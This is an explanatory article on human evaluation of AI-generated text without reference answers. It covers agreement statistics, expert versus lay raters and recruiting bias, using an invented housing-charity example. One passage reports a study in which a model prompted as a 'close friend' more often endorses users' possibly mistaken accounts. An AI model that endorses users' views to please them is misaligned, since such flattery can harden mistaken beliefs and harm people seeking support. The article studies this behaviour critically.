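# Human evaluation of generated text without gold data: choosing raters, briefing them and controlling their bias

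## What raters can measure when there is no correct answer to compare with

In human evaluation of generated text, people called raters judge text that an AI system has written, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a translation. They may score each text on a scale, accept or reject it, mark its errors or say which of two texts is better. Whoever runs the evaluation then combines these judgements into a conclusion about the system. Developers use the results to choose between systems, and researchers use them to check cheaper automatic methods.

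Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four research conferences. The share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share using a language model as the judge rose from almost nothing to 46%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the model's judgments with people's, and such a comparison can be no more reliable than the human ratings it uses.

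### Gold data and why it is often missing

The simplest way to check a text or a rater is against gold data, which are answers or labels that people already accept as correct. For generated text, gold data usually take the form of a reference output, a text that people have written or approved as an example of a good answer. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes how automatic measures score a new text by how closely it corresponds to the reference. BLEU, an old but still common measure from machine translation, counts the word sequences that the two texts share.

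Many evaluations have no gold data, partly because two people can give the same advice in entirely different words, and a reference output holds only one version. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), on systems that help people understand compiled software, reports that traditional measures scored outputs too low when they matched the reference in meaning but not in wording. Writing several references for each question multiplies the work and may help little. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, cite studies of machine translation in which extra references did little to bring automatic scores closer to human judgement.

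Experts may also differ on what the reference should contain. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, worked with a colleague to write 30 questions about recovery from back surgery, then put them to three chatbots. They wrote no answer key, because no single guideline covers the subject and surgeons' practice varies. Three other neurosurgeons, who did not know which chatbot had produced which answer, rated all 90 answers on their own judgement. If a task is new, nobody may have collected suitable examples yet. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, surveyed 61 people who build or study text generators. Of these, 59% said relevant datasets were among their three scarcest resources, and the same proportion often or always reused datasets made for a different task.

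In an invented example, a housing charity has to choose between two AI systems, A and B, to answer tenants' questions on its website. Staff put 100 questions that tenants have sent in to both systems, which gives them 200 answers. The charity has no model answers, and its advisers have no time to write 100 of them.

### Unknown answers and questions with no single answer

Some of the tenants' questions have a correct answer that the charity has simply not written down. For example, an adviser who knows the type of tenancy can use the law to answer "How much notice must my landlord give me?" Others have no single correct answer. A tenant whose landlord ignores a damp wall may ask whether to complain to the council now or write to the landlord once more. Two competent advisers could recommend different things and both be giving good advice.

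If two raters disagree about an answer on notice periods, at least one of them has made a mistake, and checking the statute would show which. Statistical methods can estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key, but they assume that a true answer exists. That assumption may not hold for the damp wall, where raters may disagree without either being mistaken. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate and separate three sources of variation in the ratings: raters may read the task differently, make careless errors, or find two options reasonable but have to pick one because the form allows only one. To capture the last case, they let raters tick every option they consider reasonable.

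Evaluators usually combine several people's ratings into one label per text and treat it as gold data. Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect of this practice, using five commercial language models as judges of toxic language. The model that looked best against the combined labels performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for more than one reasonable rating. A majority vote on the damp wall would give the charity a label for each answer but hide the advisers' disagreement.

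Raters can still identify wrong answers when a question has no single correct one. Under Kara and Işık's scoring guide, surgeons were not to mark an answer down on matters such as lifting or returning to exercise merely because it gave a range or a condition instead of a fixed date. Answers lost points if they gave a definite date outside accepted practice or advice that could harm the patient.

Raters also tend to disagree more on some items than on others. In *Beyond Text Matching*, three raters differed by two points or more on 253 of 1,233 outputs. Most of these were of middling quality, and the raters generally agreed about the clearly good and clearly poor ones. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) likewise reports that consensus among raters varies widely from one item to the next. It would help the charity to measure agreement separately for its legal questions and its judgement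 calls, since one figure for all 100 would hide any difference between them.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Without gold data, the charity cannot count how many ratings are correct, but it can examine their reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a comparable rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the same ratings. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) follows the professional standards for educational and psychological testing in defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. The same ratings can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. Tenants' clarity scores may well support the statement that tenants find B easier to read, but they provide very little evidence about whether tenants who follow B's advice keep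 their homes.

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out a model of measurement that makes the possible errors plain. Applied to ratings, it treats each score as a sum:

score = quality of the answer + rater bias + random error

For the question about the damp wall, "quality" can only mean the average score that the target population would give. The target population is the people whose judgement the charity wants the evaluation to represent.

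Random error comes from things like a misread line, tiredness or a generous mood. It raises scores about as often as it lowers them, so averaging over raters reduces it. Averaging divides its typical size by the square root of the number of raters. If it typically moves one rater's score by 1 point on a five-point scale, it typically moves the average by 0.5 points with four raters, 0.2 with 25 and 0.1 with 100.

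Rater bias is a systematic shift in scores caused by something other than the quality the charity wants to measure. Suppose B writes longer answers than A, and every rater, without noticing, adds 0.4 points for length. Whether the charity uses four raters or 100, they will overrate B by 0.4 points on average. Adding raters makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce this error, so if A is really 0.2 points better, B will still win.

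Some biases fade in a large panel. For example, strict raters offset lenient ones, provided that the panel includes both. Biases that the raters share remain, and they do the most damage when they favour one system over the other. A panel that marks everything half a point too low still measures the difference between A and B correctly.

### Measuring agreement

Reliability is the easier of the two to estimate because it only requires more than one rater to judge the same texts. Suppose two of the charity's advisers go through system A's 100 answers and accept or reject each one.

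| | Rater 2 accepts | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1 rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so raw agreement is 0.80. But each adviser accepts four answers in five, and two people who handed out verdicts at random at that rate would often agree too. They would both accept 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the answers and both reject 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

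kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 answers, the kappa estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.60.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) also recommends calculating agreement separately for each verdict, which suits the charity well. When one adviser accepts an answer, the other accepts it 87.5% of the time (70 of 80). When one rejects an answer, the other rejects it only half the time (10 of 20). This is more worrying than the overall agreement of 0.80 suggests, because the rejected answers are the ones that might harm a tenant.

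Kappa also depends on how the verdicts divide. If the advisers had both accepted 40 answers, both rejected 40 and disagreed on 20, each accepting half of those, raw agreement would still be 0.80 and kappa would be 0.60. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* describes eight raters who reached 97% agreement on one item with a kappa of only 0.027, because nearly all their responses fell in one category. Van der Lee and colleagues advise reporting percentage agreement alongside kappa for this sort of reason. In their survey of papers from 2018, only 12.5% of those with a human evaluation reported any agreement statistic, and most values lay between 0.3 and 0.5. The charity's 0.375 would have been typical, though not necessarily good.

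One unusual rater can also lower measured agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Four of them call between 30% and 45% of the recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 60% abnormal. Kappa is 0.45 for all five and 0.75 without the fifth. This difference doesn't show that the fifth obstetrician is wrong, because without gold data that rater may be careless or may be the only one to have noticed something.

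Krippendorff's alpha similarly compares agreement with chance, but it fits more study designs. It works with any number of raters, even if some raters did not see some texts, and on an ordered scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as more serious than one between 4 and 5. For the two advisers it is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. It becomes useful if the charity moves to a five-point scale and divides the 200 answers among six advisers.

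For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) gives the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or random error. Like kappa, it can be low when the texts are much alike, even if the raters are careful.

The ICC has several versions, and a report should name the one it uses. Some versions measure consistency and others measure absolute agreement, and the results differ when one rater scores lower than another throughout. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two raters judged how trustworthy the same 180 claims seemed, and their mean scores were 3.53 and 2.75. If the lower scorer had given every claim exactly 0.78 points less than the other rater, consistency would have been perfect but absolute agreement would not, though the actual gap varied between claims. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*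 explains that consistency is enough for ranking items, while a fixed pass mark requires absolute agreement. Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating both, because a higher value for consistency than for absolute agreement indicates systematic differences between raters.

An ICC can also describe the reliability of a single rater's scores or of a panel's average scores. The ICC for the average is normally higher, because averaging removes some of the random error. If the ICC for one of the charity's advisers were 0.25, the ICC for the mean of three would be (3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.50, so half the variation in the averaged scores would still come from something other than differences between the answers.

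Agreement statistics cannot detect a bias that all the raters share. If two raters both favour long answers, they will agree more. Evidence that the ratings are valid has to come from other checks, such as planting known errors in the texts to see whether raters notice them.

### Writing down the claim

Before choosing raters or a statistic, the charity should write down the claim that the evaluation must support. "B is better than A" is too vague to test. Salaudeen and colleagues advise stating what the claim is about and how far it extends beyond what was measured, because claims that extend further need stronger evidence. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template in which the claim describes the amount of a concept in a population of instances. The charity could estimate the percentage of answers (the amount) with an error that could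 cause a tenant to lose money or a home (the concept), across the questions that tenants send through the website (the population).

The claim should also name the people whose judgement would settle it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend defining the concept first, in terms that the people affected can dispute, and only then deciding whom to ask. In their example of measuring text that demeans social groups, the raters could be linguists, members of those groups or paid online workers, who bring different knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that many practitioners regarded human evaluation as the gold standard but used the term for anything from crowdsourcing to reading a few samples themselves. One interviewee said, "usually I try not to think about [users]". Reiter, in *Human Evaluation*, a lecture on experimental design, warns against asking computer science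 students to evaluate a medical system.

The charity ends up with two claims. The first, which advisers can settle, is that experienced housing advisers would find a serious error in fewer of B's answers than of A's. The second, which only tenants can settle, is that tenants without legal training would more often know what to do next after reading B's answer. Ratings on the two claims may favour different systems, so the charity should also decide, before anyone sees a rating, which claim will determine its choice.

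## Whether to use experts or ordinary readers

To test its two claims, the charity needs two panels, one of advisers and one of tenants. Two panels are more work than one, so the charity may wonder whether either group could judge both claims.

Expert raters have training or experience in the subject of the text. They can detect faults that other people miss, but they are few, they usually cost more, and they don't read as the eventual readers do. A housing adviser who knows what a possession order is may not notice that an answer never explains the term. Lay raters, who have no such training, can stand in for the eventual readers if the evaluator recruits people like those readers, but they may reward an answer that is pleasant to read but wrong.

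If the two groups generally agreed, the choice would only be a matter of cost. On some texts, however, they reach opposite verdicts.

### Opposite verdicts on the same texts

The clearest evidence comes from literary writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages from the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts per author. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with an AI passage in the style of the same author.

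Two groups judged the pairs without knowing which passage came from a person. One was the 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work. The other was 516 general readers, all graduates born in the United States or Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three of the writers and 19 general readers judged each pair for writing quality by choosing the better passage. For stylistic fidelity, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Every reader had to explain each choice in two or three sentences.

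In a second stage, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This produced another 90 pairs, and 21 general readers and three trained readers judged each pair.

The results are odds ratios. Values above 1 mean that readers favoured the AI text, and values below 1 the human text. The percentages in brackets give each ratio as the share of choices that went to the AI text.

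| AI method and criterion | Trained readers | General readers | Kappa, trained | Kappa, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompting, stylistic fidelity | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning, stylistic fidelity | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) | 0.54 | 0.26 |

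The odds ratios look more extreme than the percentages because of how the study defines them. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, its odds of winning are p / (1 − p), and the human text's odds are (1 − p) / p. Dividing one by the other gives:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

With p = 0.74, this comes to about 8.1, which fits the reported 8.16. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers chose the AI text in about 27% of cases. Treating 0.13 as ordinary odds would wrongly give 12%.

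Under ordinary prompting, trained readers clearly preferred the human writing, while general readers modestly preferred the AI writing on quality and had no significant preference on fidelity. An evaluator who recruited only one group would have drawn a confident conclusion about writing quality that the other group would have contradicted.

Fine-tuning changed the trained readers' preference, and both groups now preferred the AI text on both criteria, although general readers still did so by a wider margin. The gap between experts and lay readers therefore depends on the texts, so an evaluator can't look up a fixed correction for it. The models in this study date from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the newest systems.

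The general readers' ratings are useful even though their kappa values were low, meaning they hardly agreed with one another beyond chance. There were enough readers to give a precise average, and the 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio on quality ran from 1.53 to 2.15, entirely above 1. A publisher who wants to know what share of readers would choose each text needs that average most.

The trained readers had written the human passages, and they had the same training as the other writers whose work they judged. The study therefore can't show whether they recognised good writing or their own school's idea of it.

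*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same outcome but appears to share its expert data with the first experiment. Both papers describe 28 writers, 150 prompted and 90 fine-tuned pairs, the same ethics approval number and the same expert kappas, so the expert results should count only once as evidence. The newer paper has 131 lay judges instead of 516, and it is unclear whether they are a subset of the larger group.

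The two papers give different figures, partly because Chakrabarty and Dhillon took a majority vote within each panel before counting, which tends to enlarge any leaning a panel has. Their experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of prompted pairs, compared with about 73% of individual choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found no significant difference between experts and lay judges after fine-tuning, whereas the larger study did. The smaller analysis had only 90 majority verdicts per group, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size.

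### What each group rewards

The written explanations help show why the verdicts differed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, and mentioned emotional effect in general terms. Experts wrote more (an average of 126 words, against 79 for lay judges) and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view and what an image contributed to the passage.

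One lay judge, comparing two imitations of David Foster Wallace, asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" Wallace was famous for very long sentences. The complaint is valid as a report of one reader's experience, but as a judgement of imitation it counts against the text that better imitated Wallace.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the same difference across studies that had reached conflicting conclusions about AI stories. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability, range of vocabulary and changes in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader had scored higher. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most in each reader's model.

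The method divided the raters into two groups, although it had no information about who was an expert. The group of mostly lay readers gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, while the group of mostly critics and professional writers gave more weight to variety of theme, rhetoric and sentiment. Literature students fell into both groups.

The share of comparisons that favoured AI stories also ranged from 58% in a dataset with lay readers to 13% and 2% in the two with experts. This gap may not be due to the readers alone, because the texts differed too. The lay readers compared film synopses by a small language model with synopses by average writers, while the experts in the dataset with the 2% figure compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. None of the five datasets included both lay readers and professional critics, so the two reader groups may partly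 reflect differences in the stories and the rating forms. The results of Marco and colleagues are consistent with those of Chakrabarty and colleagues, but Chakrabarty and colleagues provide stronger evidence because both kinds of reader in their study saw the same pairs.

### Faults that readers don't notice

In emotional support, a reply that readers like could make things worse, whereas preferring the wrong imitation of Wallace harms nobody. Suppose someone writes that a friend hasn't answered a message and must be angry. A reply can comfort them, suggest another explanation, or agree that the friend is being cruel. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) calls these behaviours soothing, reframing and endorsing. Endorsing means agreeing with the person's account of what happened or of who is to blame, which may harden a mistaken view.

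In one study, GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts in three ways: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend role raised endorsement by 0.21 standard deviations, while the therapist role lowered it by 0.10.

The researchers next showed 94 American adults one post each, with its three replies in random order. These lay raters found the replies about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. The friend and therapist scores were equivalent within the half-point margin the researchers had set in advance. That margin is generous for this scale, but the estimated difference was only 0.10.

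Besides giving an overall impression, lay raters filled in a simplified version of the scoring scheme, so they were looking for endorsement. Two raters with clinical training had independently scored 60 of the same replies, and both marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 instances. The majority of lay raters caught 18 of these (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%), compared with 86% of the soothing behaviours. When both experts marked an endorsing behaviour as absent, lay raters agreed 86% of the time, so they rarely raised false alarms.

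The expert side is the weak point of this comparison, because there were only two experts and their agreement on endorsement was low, with a kappa of 0.40 and a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Counting only the instances that both experts marked reduces the problem, since these were probably the clearer ones, but it doesn't make their judgments gold data. The lay raters were reading about other people's troubles, and someone in distress might judge a reply differently. Chi and colleagues did not follow anyone to see whether endorsement did harm, and they point out that agreement can be the right response to someone who has suffered an injustice.

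Even with those reservations, the study shows that a good helpfulness score is poor evidence that a reply is free of a particular fault. The charity could easily have the same problem. A tenant who wants to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler may like a reply that agrees, while an adviser might see that following it would put the tenancy at risk.

### Two comparisons from 2021 and what came after

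Evaluators had worried about cheap ratings from ordinary readers for some years before these studies. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared ratings from three English teachers with ratings from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Both groups rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often strayed from their prompts.

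When crowd workers saw only one kind of story at a time, they could hardly tell GPT-2's stories from human ones. On a five-point scale for relevance to the prompt, they gave GPT-2's stories an average of 3.44, while three batches of workers gave the human stories averages between 3.46 and 3.71. The teachers, who also rated the two kinds separately, gave GPT-2 2.54 and the human stories 3.82. When crowd workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, their ratings were much closer to the teachers', averaging 2.70 for GPT-2 and 3.49 for the human stories.

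The teachers' advantage may come as much from practice as from knowledge. Each teacher rated all 400 stories, and they said their scoring settled after the first 10 to 20, whereas most workers rated only one or two. Many workers also spent too little time to have read the stories properly.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found a similar split in machine translation. Professional translators and crowd workers scored the same human and machine translations on the same seven-point scale. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, from English into German and from Chinese into English. The crowd workers ranked one human translation into German fifth out of ten and one from Chinese seventh.

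The German case was a deliberate paraphrase that kept the meaning but avoided literal wording. Freitag and colleagues took its low rank as a sign that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. An earlier paper, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), described a project across 11 languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations more generously than professionals did. The 2021 comparison was unbalanced, because each passage received three professional ratings but only one from the crowd.

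Both 2021 studies assumed that human text was better than machine text, so raters who failed to prefer it had made a mistake. That was reasonable for GPT-2, but it no longer works as a general check on raters. In the fine-tuning stage of the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, even trained readers preferred the AI text. Showing the two texts side by side, which had helped the crowd workers in 2021, did not make the general readers agree with the trained ones.

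Translation has changed in the same way. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) had 13 professional translators examine English-to-Russian translations by seven leading systems and one person. Two of the systems beat the human translation on a weighted count of errors. The best system and the human translator were almost level on the professionals' overall ratings for accuracy and fluency, at 83.87 and 83.94 out of 100. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, which had a system in the comparison, though not one of the two that beat the human translation.

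Their study also helps separate expertise from care, because it has three groups of raters. The table shows how many errors each group marked per passage and the median time per translation.

| Raters | Errors marked | Major errors | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original raters in WMT24, a yearly translation contest | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| In-house raters with good English but no required translation background | 3.34 | 1.68 | 2.46 |
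| Professional translators | 4.66 | 1.74 | 6.31 |

The in-house raters used nearly the same procedure as the contest raters, with some added examples of errors, but took about four times as long and marked five times as many errors. They marked almost as many major errors as the professionals, who followed a different and more detailed procedure. Similar counts don't prove that the two groups marked the same errors, and without gold data a long list could include false alarms. Still, the in-house raters closed about two thirds of the gap between the contest raters and the professionals, though they weren't required to have professional training. If the charity can't get enough advisers, it should not assume that hurried lay ratings show the best lay raters can do.

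### Better raters or a different question

People interpret this evidence in two ways. Some conclude that experts judge the same thing as lay readers but make fewer mistakes. Others conclude that the two groups judge different things, so neither group's ratings can correct the other's.

If lay raters are just less accurate experts, giving them more time or a better layout, or averaging over more of them, should move their verdict towards the experts'. This happened when crowd workers saw stories side by side, and it seems to have happened with the in-house translation raters. But when researchers collected 19 general readers' judgements of literary quality for every pair, the average still fell on the opposite side from the trained readers, which carelessness and random error can't explain.

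A shared bias could explain the result if the general readers were judging the same quality as the experts and smooth prose consistently misled them. But calling this a bias requires a definition of "better written" that doesn't depend on what readers think. The study asked only which passage was better overall, so a person who reads novels for pleasure and prefers the smoother passage hasn't made an error.

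Other criteria depend less on taste. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about stylistic fidelity, they showed readers the author's original. General readers split almost evenly between the prompted AI text and the human text, while trained readers had a strong preference and agreed with one another fairly well. The trained readers probably saw something the others missed. Lay raters judging endorsement in emotional support likewise overlooked many of the relevant behaviours, even though they had the list.

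*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites agreement figures from SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries. Agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers. Among the experts it was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 after a second. The experts had the same expertise both times, so the improvement came from the process. Agreement alone would not have settled which panel to use, because it favoured the crowd workers after one round and the experts after two.

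Experts are also weaker judges of some questions, such as whether a reader will understand the text. An adviser can only predict whether tenants will understand an answer, but the charity can observe it by having tenants read the answer and say what they would do next. Advisers may predict well, but the charity can only find that out by asking tenants.

Each position is right about some criteria. Experts are usually better at judging faults that exist whether or not the reader notices them, such as a wrong notice period or a mistranslated sentence, although careful lay raters can sometimes get close. For preference and understanding, the evaluator wants to measure the target population's response, which experts can only estimate. Literary merit and good bedside manner lie somewhere in between, and for these the evaluator has to say whose standard the claim refers to.

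### Splitting the criteria between two panels

Many evaluations make both kinds of claim, so it is sensible to divide the criteria, the qualities that raters judge, between experts and ordinary readers. Chi and colleagues recommend a similar approach for emotional support, in which users rate whether a reply feels helpful, clinically informed measures cover specific behaviours, and AI judges apply those measures to large numbers of replies. The evidence for split panels is mostly indirect, because it comes from studies in which one panel missed what the other saw rather than from trials in which split panels led to better decisions.

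Suppose the charity's two panels give these results, leaving aside for now how much of the difference is chance.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without a serious error (advisers) | 96% | 91% |
| Answers after which tenants know what to do next (tenants) | 61% | 78% |

A single score would hide the decision that the charity most needs to discuss, which is how many serious errors it will accept in exchange for clearer answers. The same ratings can favour either system, depending on the weights. With equal weights, B wins by 84.5 to 78.5. If freedom from errors counts four times as much, A wins by 89.0 to 88.4.

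It would be better to report the two results separately and apply a rule chosen in advance. For example, the charity could reject any system with serious errors in more than 5% of its answers, then choose the clearest of the rest. Under that rule it would choose A, and it would also know that A's answers need rewriting, since 39% of them confuse tenants. A clear answer with a serious error may be more dangerous than a confusing one because tenants are more likely to act on it.

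Reporting the two panels separately is just as important when they rate the same criterion. In the prompted condition of the literary study, each pair received three choices from trained readers and 19 from general readers. Pooling all 22 would have given the AI text about 53% of the votes for quality, a near tie that would have hidden the trained readers' strong preference for the human text and the general readers' lean towards the AI text. The pooled figure would also have depended on how many of each group the researchers recruited.

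Splitting the criteria can also save money, because experts are expensive. The literary study paid trained readers $75 for ten judgements of quality. If an adviser needs five minutes to check an answer for errors, 200 answers take nearly 17 hours. Asking advisers to score friendliness and clarity too would lengthen the job and produce ratings that the charity shouldn't rely on, since the target population could judge those qualities better.

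Experts are not always expensive, however. Karpinska and colleagues spent $144 on crowd workers to rate 200 stories, $187.50 on teachers they knew and $262.50 on teachers from a freelance website. For a task like that, saving money is a weak reason to settle for crowd workers.

Automatic judges may be able to do some of the experts' rating. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes one that locates translation errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. Its developers needed new expert ratings to establish this, and the charity would also need advisers to check some answers before trusting such a judge on housing law.

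If the charity isn't sure whether it needs two panels, it can run a small trial in which advisers and tenants both rate the same 20 answers on every criterion. Where their ratings differ, it should check whose judgement its claim is about. The table applies this check to the claims evaluators most often want to make.

| Claim | Who should judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains no serious legal, medical or factual error | Experts in that subject | Other readers may like an answer without being able to check it |
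| The translation keeps the meaning of the original | Professional translators, or trained bilingual raters with enough time | Hurried raters miss most of the errors that careful ones mark |
| The reply avoids a harmful behaviour that specialists have defined | Experts | Lay raters missed 12 of 30 endorsing behaviours even with a list to guide them |
| The text meets a profession's standards, such as those of literary editors | Members of that profession | The claim is about their standards |
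| Readers prefer A to B | The target population | Experts may prefer the opposite |
| Readers understand the text and can act on it | The target population, who should write down what they would do next | Experts can only predict this |
| Specialists find the text useful in their work | Those specialists | The experts are also the target population |
| The text is safe to follow and easy to use | Both, with experts on errors and the target population on understanding | Neither group can judge both, so report two results and set the decision rule beforehand |

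## Recruiting experts and interpreting their disagreement

The charity wants advisers to look for serious errors in the answers, but advisers' expertise varies. Someone who has spent ten years helping people with mortgage arrears may know little about eviction from a shared house. Before advertising for raters, the charity should work out what they would need to know to spot the errors it is worried about.

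### Choosing and testing the experts

To spot a serious error, a rater needs to know current tenancy law where the tenants live and to have done enough casework to foresee what tenants will do with an answer. A property lawyer who has never advised anyone in arrears might approve a legally correct answer that leads tenants to miss a payment.

Real expertise can also be of little use for a particular criterion. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication specialists rate conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. For six criteria, such as whether the person felt understood, they compared these ratings with reports from the people who had received the support. The median kappa with those reports was 0.11 for the specialists and 0.33 for lay raters. The lay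 raters and the recipients may both have scored generously, which would make them look more alike. Even so, the specialists' training does not seem to have helped them predict how supported the recipients felt.

Once the charity knows what expertise it needs, it can check credentials. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a thorough way to do this. The OpenAI team compared work by AI models with work by professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and journalists. Applicants needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The team accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks, and its experts averaged 14 years' experience.

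These checks applied to the professionals who wrote the tasks. The team brought in additional experts from the same occupations to do the grading, and may have screened them differently. Readers of an evaluation should check whether the credentials it reports belong to the task writers or the graders, because the task writers' credentials are not evidence that the graders were qualified.

Years in the job show that an applicant can advise tenants, but finding faults in 200 answers that somebody else wrote is a different skill, which the charity can test directly. It could give each applicant ten answers to questions that the law settles, with a planted error in five of them. It could then count both the errors found and the good answers wrongly rejected, because an applicant who rejects everything will find all five errors. With so few answers, the difference between finding three errors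 and finding four could easily be luck, so the test can only screen out people who are clearly unsuited to the work.

The test should leave out judgement calls like the damp wall. If the charity's manager marks applicants on whether they agree that a tenant should write to the landlord first, the panel will share the manager's view, and their later agreement will mean very little.

The charity also has to match raters to subjects. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had three doctors compare AI models on medical tasks. The doctors were a professor of pathophysiology, a neurologist and a specialist in cancer and blood disease, and all three rated every task regardless of specialty. They gave many "neutral" verdicts in specialised areas, which Kocaman and colleagues take as a sign that the panel's knowledge was too narrow.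 A neutral verdict can mean either "these answers are equally good" or "I can't tell". With a separate option for "outside my knowledge", the charity could distinguish the two and see which questions to send to another adviser.

### Conflicts of interest and personal networks

A well-qualified adviser may still have a reason to prefer one system. The charity should exclude anyone who built or sells one of the systems. If an adviser has a weaker tie, such as past paid work for a developer, the charity can keep them as a rater, publish the connection and check whether the result changes without their ratings.

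Researchers who rate the texts in their own study also have a conflict of interest. They know which result they hope for, and they tend to apply the rubric as they meant it rather than as they wrote it. Kara and Işık avoided this by having three other surgeons rate the answers on back surgery. But in the study by Kumar and colleagues, all three experts were co-authors, and one had trained with another.

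Kumar and colleagues tested whether language models or crowd workers came closer to experts' ratings. They gave the models instructions based on their own reading of the research, along with three examples scored by the experts. In three of the four collections of conversations, the crowd ratings came from earlier studies, whose raters could not have seen these examples. The models matched the experts much better than the crowd did, with a median kappa of 0.60 against 0.20, but they also had more help in matching these particular experts.

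Experts recruited through personal networks can share opinions that are less common among experts in general. Suppose 60% of all housing advisers think a tenant with a damp wall can go straight to the council, but 90% of the lead adviser's former colleagues think so, because they all learned the job in the same office. If the charity recruits from those colleagues, it will measure something close to 90%, whether it recruits five or 50. These recruits will also agree with one another more than advisers in general do, so the charity may mistake the effect of their shared training for reliability.

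*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) used fifteen experts to rate simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Some were coauthors, and the others were recruited through networks of practitioners of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. This choice was reasonable because the criteria came from that method and other counsellors might not have understood them. The scores therefore reflect practitioners' standards, and the study can't show how far other counsellors would have agreed. Kiuchi and colleagues declare that the lead author directs the organisation that paid for the work. The lead author did no rating.

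The charity can reduce the problem by advertising through several advice organisations and accepting no more than two people from any one office. If it records how each adviser heard about the work, it can later compare the ratings of those who came through friends with everyone else's.

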